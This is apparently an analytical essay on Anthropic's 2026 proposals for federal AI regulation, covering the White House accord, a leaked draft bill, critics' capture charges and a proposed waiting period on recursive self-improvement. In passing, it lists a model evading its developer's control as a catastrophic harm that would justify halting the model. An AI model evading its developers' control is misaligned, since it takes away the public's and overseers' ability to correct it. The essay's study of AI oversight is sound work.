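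Hedley's outline is better evidence about timing than these general worries because it closely resembles the second and third steps of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If Amodei already favoured something like it in 2017, he did not invent coordination to protect a lead that Anthropic gained nine years later.

Alexander also argues that these plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". Events in 2026 support him. The warnings about Mythos-class models helped bring about the order that took Fable 5 off the market, and the September essay angered the White House, which Anthropic needed for any waiver. But companies do sometimes adopt bad plans, so his argument doesn't rule the plots out.

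Alexander best answers the accusation's claim about motive, and he weakens its claim about timing. He does not rebut the other two claims, because a leading developer can be sincere and still propose a threshold that catches its rivals, or duties that it already performs. Ferguson's objection also still applies, because a barrier to entry has the same effect whatever its proponent believed.

### The White House accord

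Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

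| What OpenAI or Amodei had asked for | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| A mandatory national law | Voluntary promises, which "it may make sense to codify" later |
| Monitoring of models during development | Internal controls during training and deployment, and a team to check them |
| Evaluators with employee-like access and the right to publish | An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who reports to a committee of the board |
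| Common tests | Regular meetings to establish standards and best practices |
| Agreed limits on the pace of progress | None |

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can hire an evaluator it likes. It is close to the voluntary part of Lehane's plan and to the first step of Amodei's, but with weaker evaluators than Amodei proposed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei counted the accord as progress on embedded evaluators and then asked for legislation.

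The accord does little to help the signatories against smaller rivals, because it binds only the companies that signed. It would help them more if Congress later required the same steps of everyone training a frontier model, because the fixed cost of a board committee and an outside auditor would weigh most on young companies. The signatories' regular meetings also carry an antitrust risk. Companies that meet to discuss best practice could easily end up discussing release dates, and Trump's signature does not exempt them from the Sherman Act.

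### A lead worth protecting

Both companies made their September requests from a strong position. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra six days before Lehane's post, according to AFP. Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf notes. The timing fits the critics' charge, but the Hugging Face attack gave both companies a pressing reason to speak then. OpenAI has been less consistent than Anthropic. Altman asked for licences in 2023, then in 2025 opposed requiring government approval before release. His company now wanted compulsory evaluation before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

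An American law of this kind would most affect Google, Meta and xAI, which have plenty of money. Sacks complained about evaluators policing companies that "aren't even at the frontier", which may describe some of these three. The law would not apply to Chinese developers, who could use the time to catch up. Amodei wanted to prevent that with the chip controls and action against distillation that he had requested in July.

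The proposals would burden OpenAI and Anthropic to very different degrees. Monitoring and embedded evaluators would add little to what the two companies had already built or promised. A limit on the pace of progress could postpone the next model and the revenue from it, a serious setback for a company about to go public. But if the limit applied equally to everyone, neither leader would have to fear losing its place, so their support for it is weaker evidence of their motives than a long unilateral pause would be.

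Both companies have paused some work at their own expense, but neither has promised to slow down for long if the others refuse. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose list of complaints thezvi reprints, cites Anthropic's comment after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will find it very hard to give up first place, even if its warnings are sincere.

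## Anthropic's draft federal bill and its November 2026 proposal

On 16 October 2026, two and a half weeks after Anthropic signed the White House accord, Politico reported that the company had been privately showing members of Congress its own draft bill. This time the loudest complaints came from people who wanted strict rules for frontier AI. They thought the draft would protect Anthropic from the government. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a law that was stricter than the draft on nearly every point they had raised.

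### How the draft would halt a model

Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in its June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill's scope using the framework's thresholds, which exclude companies whose AI revenue and research budget are both modest.

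A covered developer would have to test its models for serious risks, publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. The government could halt a model only through the following steps:

1. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically examines the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided the fee does not depend on the result.
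2. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
3. If the department decides that the risk meets the legal standard, it may ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. A judge of that court grants or refuses the order. No other federal department, agency or officer may suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

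The 72-hour reporting period starts when the assessment ends. An evaluator that noticed something alarming in the first week of a two-month review would apparently have no duty to report it for another seven weeks, though it could presumably do so voluntarily.

Giving the power to the Commerce Department alone would suit Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, but it could not order Anthropic to stop running or developing it.

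### What the department would have to prove

The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that this threshold leaves out other harms, such as fraud. The threshold also seems to leave out chemical and nuclear weapons, which California's SB 53 covers.

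The casualty and damage figures come from SB 53, which uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for and report, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to define when the government may act. SB 53 also refers to a "material" risk, and Anthropic used the same word in June. Replacing it with "imminent" makes the standard much harder to meet. If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, the danger is present from the day of release, but nobody can predict whether someone will use the model that way next week or in three years, so a judge could accept every test result and still find that the risk was not imminent.

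A standard that depends on imminence can also prioritise the smaller danger. A 90 per cent chance that a model will kill 60 people this week means 54 expected deaths. A 1 per cent chance that another model will kill a million people within the next two years means 10,000. The first looks much more like an imminent risk, so a judge might well halt that model and leave the other running.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin found further obstacles in the text, in comments that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in his thezvi newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The head of the agency would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to that explanation. The draft also requires the judge to consider how a halt would harm the developer and others, but Calvin says it lists no considerations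 on the other side.

Under its own policy, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. The draft bill would give officials with the same doubt no power to act. Halting a model is more drastic than adding safeguards, which justifies requiring more evidence, but probably not this much more.

### Which state laws would go

The draft would override state and local rules on public disclosure of risks, outside audits and the reporting of critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Rules on those subjects make up most of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The override would also cover the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, which Anthropic had supported.

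Calvin objected most to a provision that seemed intended to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. A state court can normally order a company to stop doing something dangerous before anyone is hurt. The draft would keep state liability law, so victims could still sue for money after being harmed, but by Calvin's reading only the federal government could have a model halted before it caused harm. He concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

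Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, reminded Anthropic that in June it had accepted preemption only in return for a federal law at least as strong as its framework. He argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, and weaker than some state laws on internal use of models, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. He said the draft should therefore not have included preemption under Anthropic's own standard.

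### The FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a comparable bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, which they later split into separate bills. Obernolte introduced the one on frontier safety on 23 July as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, whose duties vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

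The discussion draft placed its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Licensed auditors would check them every six months, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft used the same 50-person and $1 billion figures as California. Its audit duties and broadest limits on state law would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

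| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for halting a model | Missing reports, an unsuitable evaluator, or a significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards | An imminent risk of catastrophe | Stronger emergency shutdown power than in Anthropic's draft |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court if legislators prefer | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government |
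| Evaluators | An agency could rate them and assign the best ones at random | The developer chooses from a register; no licence needed | Independent verification organisations |
| Power to write new rules | An agency reviews at least once a year who is covered | Almost none | Very strong |
| State laws | Displaced narrowly, and only by an equally strong federal law | Displaced on disclosure, audits and incidents, and apparently on halting models | Replaced by national standards on frontier safety |

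Much of the table's information about the FRONTIER Act's powers comes from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and gave the company credit for writing one at all. He preferred it to the FRONTIER Act in some respects, because the draft's auditors would work continuously and have better access to information. But he was surprised that they would need no government licence. He expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

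The FRONTIER Act is a compromise. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the original discussion draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, called the later bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). Trahan's office said the new bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois safety laws under federal control, so others besides Anthropic were asking for preemption. Among these sponsors, however, only Anthropic had earlier promised to hold out for more.

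### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz called the draft unacceptable and accused Anthropic's policy staff of protecting the company's business at the expense of safety. He had not yet read the bill and relied on people who had. But several of them were specialists, and their readings mostly agreed. The timing especially angered him. Safety advocates had been preparing to fight this kind of bargain in the weeks between the November election and the new Congress, when Republicans could still trade a modest federal law for an end to state laws.

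Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered on X that weekend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints his post and argues with it point by point. Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said some ideas, such as those in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, were too new to put into legal language.

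On preemption, he wrote that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or federal level. He said Anthropic would revise the text to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The change on shutdowns partly addresses Calvin's objection, although being able to shut down a model is different from being ordered to do so.

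Cimino defended the high bar for halting a model as a guard against abuse, but accepted that it "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to emergency action against dangers in the workplace. Mowshowitz replied that workplace-safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer, so the comparison supports a faster procedure than Anthropic proposed. He wanted officials to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also pointed out that officials would rely on the findings of an evaluator the developer had picked.

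Cimino's argument about abuse is stronger than the comparison. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June came without a detailed explanation or a hearing. Bullock, who wanted a stronger law, agreed that an emergency shutdown power is the one a president who disliked a particular company could most easily misuse. However, having a court review an emergency order within days would limit abuse without first requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe.

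Cimino also said that the draft would leave export controls alone. The June order was an export control, so the draft apparently would not stop the Commerce Department from issuing the same order again, even if Anthropic designed the draft to prevent a repeat.

Calvin had made a broader attack, listing nine actions that he thought did not fit Anthropic's stated mission, from its deals for $500 billion in computing to the draft bill. In a reply that Mowshowitz also reprints, Amodei called some of these ordinary business and conceded that others, including the draft, could have been handled better. He then listed choices that had cost the company money. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February, he wrote, but did not sell them to the public until June, and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Its biology safeguards block so many harmless requests that competitors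 advertise their own models as more permissive.

Amodei added that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. If true, others were responsible for the cuts made in the summer of 2025. Drafts or letters could confirm this, but he offered only his own account. His examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but they do not explain why its lobbyists were offering Congress a weaker law than the one it had asked for in public.

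### A charge in the opposite direction

Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its competitors, while Calvin and Mowshowitz accused it of seeking rules that would hardly bind Anthropic itself. Their accusation is closer to corrosive capture, and evidence for it often counts against Sacks's.

The high bar for halting a model would protect Google and Meta as much as Anthropic. It would help publishers of open-weight models even more, because their models could easily have failed the June framework's test. Under the October draft, the government would also have to prove that the catastrophe is imminent. A company trying to drive out open-weight rivals would have kept the June test.

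Both charges could still be true, because the bill could be too weak to protect the public and still slightly favour the leading developer. The reports and evaluations are fixed costs, which take the smallest share of revenue at the largest companies, while the limits on officials' power to halt a model would most help the company that builds dangerous models first. A developer that had just reached $600 million in AI revenue and trailed the leaders by a year would pay for evaluators every year, but officials would have little reason to halt a model no better than ones already on the market. Anthropic would pay a much smaller share of its revenue and gain protection it might need. The draft would not cover most start-ups, so only the complaint that the bill is too weak would apply in their case.

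### Five rules for a federal law

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed rules for companies at or near the frontier. He called it "an early outline", and it lacks the draft bill's legal detail. Mynavi News gives the fullest account of the five rules. The table lists each rule with what Anthropic says it is doing now.

| Proposed rule | What Anthropic says it does now | What a law would add |
|---|---|---|
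| Assess risks before releasing a model, and when starting to train it or use it internally; disclose serious incidents | Has begun assessing internal training and use | A legal duty to assess and disclose |
| Allow tests and audits by an agency or licensed outsiders; officials may stop training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable | Tests its models and has had METR examine its models and safety practices | The power to stop it |
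| Give independent evaluators access like that of employees | Works with embedded evaluators | A promise it could no longer withdraw |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one; an agency may extend this | Plans to try a 14-day wait | 46 to 76 more days, and possible extensions |
| Meet safety and security standards matched to a model's ability, or face a halt to training or deployment | Has delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment | A standard set by somebody else |

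These rules address much of the October criticism. Auditors would need a licence, as Bullock had wanted, and officials could act on an unacceptable risk without showing that disaster was imminent. Their powers would extend to training, unlike those in the June framework. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law could still be sued.

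Anthropic's present practice is weakest on the access it gives evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that evaluators at the leading developers do useful work but do not get an employee's full access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. In November, METR published a study of Anthropic with large parts redacted. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote in his own name, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that the redactions made the finding hard to check.

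The six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait beyond January if the work was not good enough, which the company alone will decide.

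Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models. It probably gave up little at first, because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes.

### What the waiting period would slow

The waiting period is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from speeding up with each generation of models. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. During the wait, a developer could still use the new model for safety and security work while people studied it. The developer could also continue other research with the old model.

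An invented example shows how much research a developer would lose. Suppose it finishes a new model every 120 days, and the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one did. If the developer waits w days before using it, the amount of research it completes in the cycle, measured in days at the old pace, is

R = w + k(120 − w)

| Wait | Research lost if k = 1.2 | Research lost if k = 3 |
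|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 8% |
| 60 days | 8% | 33% |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 50% |

The wait slows research only slightly when a new model is of little help, and much more when the model would greatly speed up work on its successor. That is sensible for a safety rule. Anthropic would give up much less under its trial than under the law, since at either value of k, a 60-day wait means losing more than four times as much research as a 14-day one. The trial would still let the company find out how a wait works in practice.

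Ball supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. But in his post, which appeared shortly before Amodei's essay, he worried that fear of recursive self-improvement was leading to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. That objection would apply to a 60-day wait if it covered modest improvements. Amodei would limit the wait to models with a large gain in ability, but a developer could then avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, so an agency would have to decide when a series of small gains counts as a large one.

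### Whom the rules would bind

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are at the frontier, so all five rules would bind them. OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators, and both OpenAI and Google had signed the White House accord. For OpenAI and Google too, the waiting period and the power to stop training would probably be the largest additions to their existing commitments.

Google might feel the wait most. It released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, between mid-October and 18 November, which is less time than a single 60-day wait. Some of them may have been too small an advance to count. But Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, so it presumably had something to lose from a delay.

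Under Amodei's outline, a smaller American developer well behind the frontier would have no duties. If it caught up, all the requirements would apply, including the wait, and it would also need evaluators and security good enough for its models' abilities. The outline describes coverage by closeness to the frontier, and it is unclear whether a bill would keep the June framework's revenue and spending thresholds. Keeping them would let a small company reach the frontier without taking on the duties, while dropping them would give start-ups more reason to complain.

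The wait could help followers, depending on which models Congress counted as much more capable. If the law compared each new model with the best one in the world, only the leader would have to wait, and its rivals could keep working at full speed. Everyone near the frontier would have to wait if the law instead compared each model with its developer's previous one. A wait that applied only to the leader would be a temporary version of Jeremy Howard's June proposal if the leader also let competitors use the model for frontier research.

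A Chinese developer of open-weight models could escape most of this, because American officials could at most keep American companies from hosting or using its models. Amodei said American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wanted stricter export controls to preserve that lead. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that he asked Congress to include three bills on export controls in the annual defence bill. The five rules would therefore fall directly on American developers, while the export controls would fall on chipmakers and Chinese developers.

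### Reactions and rival bills

Le Pogam, the start-up founder who said the rules would keep competitors out, also thought the plan would fail if the regulator failed. His reason was that Amodei spent pages on making AI behave well and none on the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Anthropic had raised much the same worry when defending its October draft. The November outline would require officials to follow clear procedures, but Amodei left open whether they would first need to persuade a judge.

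Mowshowitz praised the essay's position on state laws and liability but doubted that some of the rules would have any force. He could not see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant developer would find hard to game. He expected companies to write a separate safety document for the law, as Anthropic had done for SB 53. This is a serious problem for the reporting rules but less of one for the wait, since an evaluator inside the company could check when staff began using a model.

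Politicians were also considering other plans. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for developers who ignored the ban. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a package that could include it, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, so a law passed after that might displace fewer state rules.

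### From the draft to the essay

Anthropic was a leading developer when it made both proposals. It asked for the waiting period just as its own models were speeding up its research, which fits the accusation that developers ask for rules once they are ahead. But Amodei asked before any company could build a successor without human involvement, so he was early on that ability. The timing of the October draft is harder to defend, because it largely repeated the June framework after the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's own warnings had given Congress reason to go further.

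Neither proposal was aimed at small companies. Under the framework's thresholds, the draft would cover mainly Anthropic's richest rivals, and it would be less strict with open-weight publishers than the framework was. The November rules would cover any developer that reached the frontier, with no clear exemption for young companies.

The draft would have put little burden on Anthropic, which already did most of what it required, and overriding state laws might have saved the company money. The November rules would be a real burden because they would impose a longer wait and let officials stop a training run. Anthropic would lose less commercially if its main competitors faced the same limits.

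The leaked text gives some support to Sacks's contrast between Amodei's "high-minded words" and the "mercenary deeds" of his political staff. The lobbyists asked for more protection from the government, which the company's public statements had not led readers to expect, but a start-up below the threshold would have lost nothing by it. The November essay corrected several of the faults that critics had found, although the changes could hurt a company that had just sold shares to the public. The next version of the bill that Anthropic's lobbyists take to Congress will be better evidence than either document, because it will show whether they are asking for the 60-day wait and the power to stop training.
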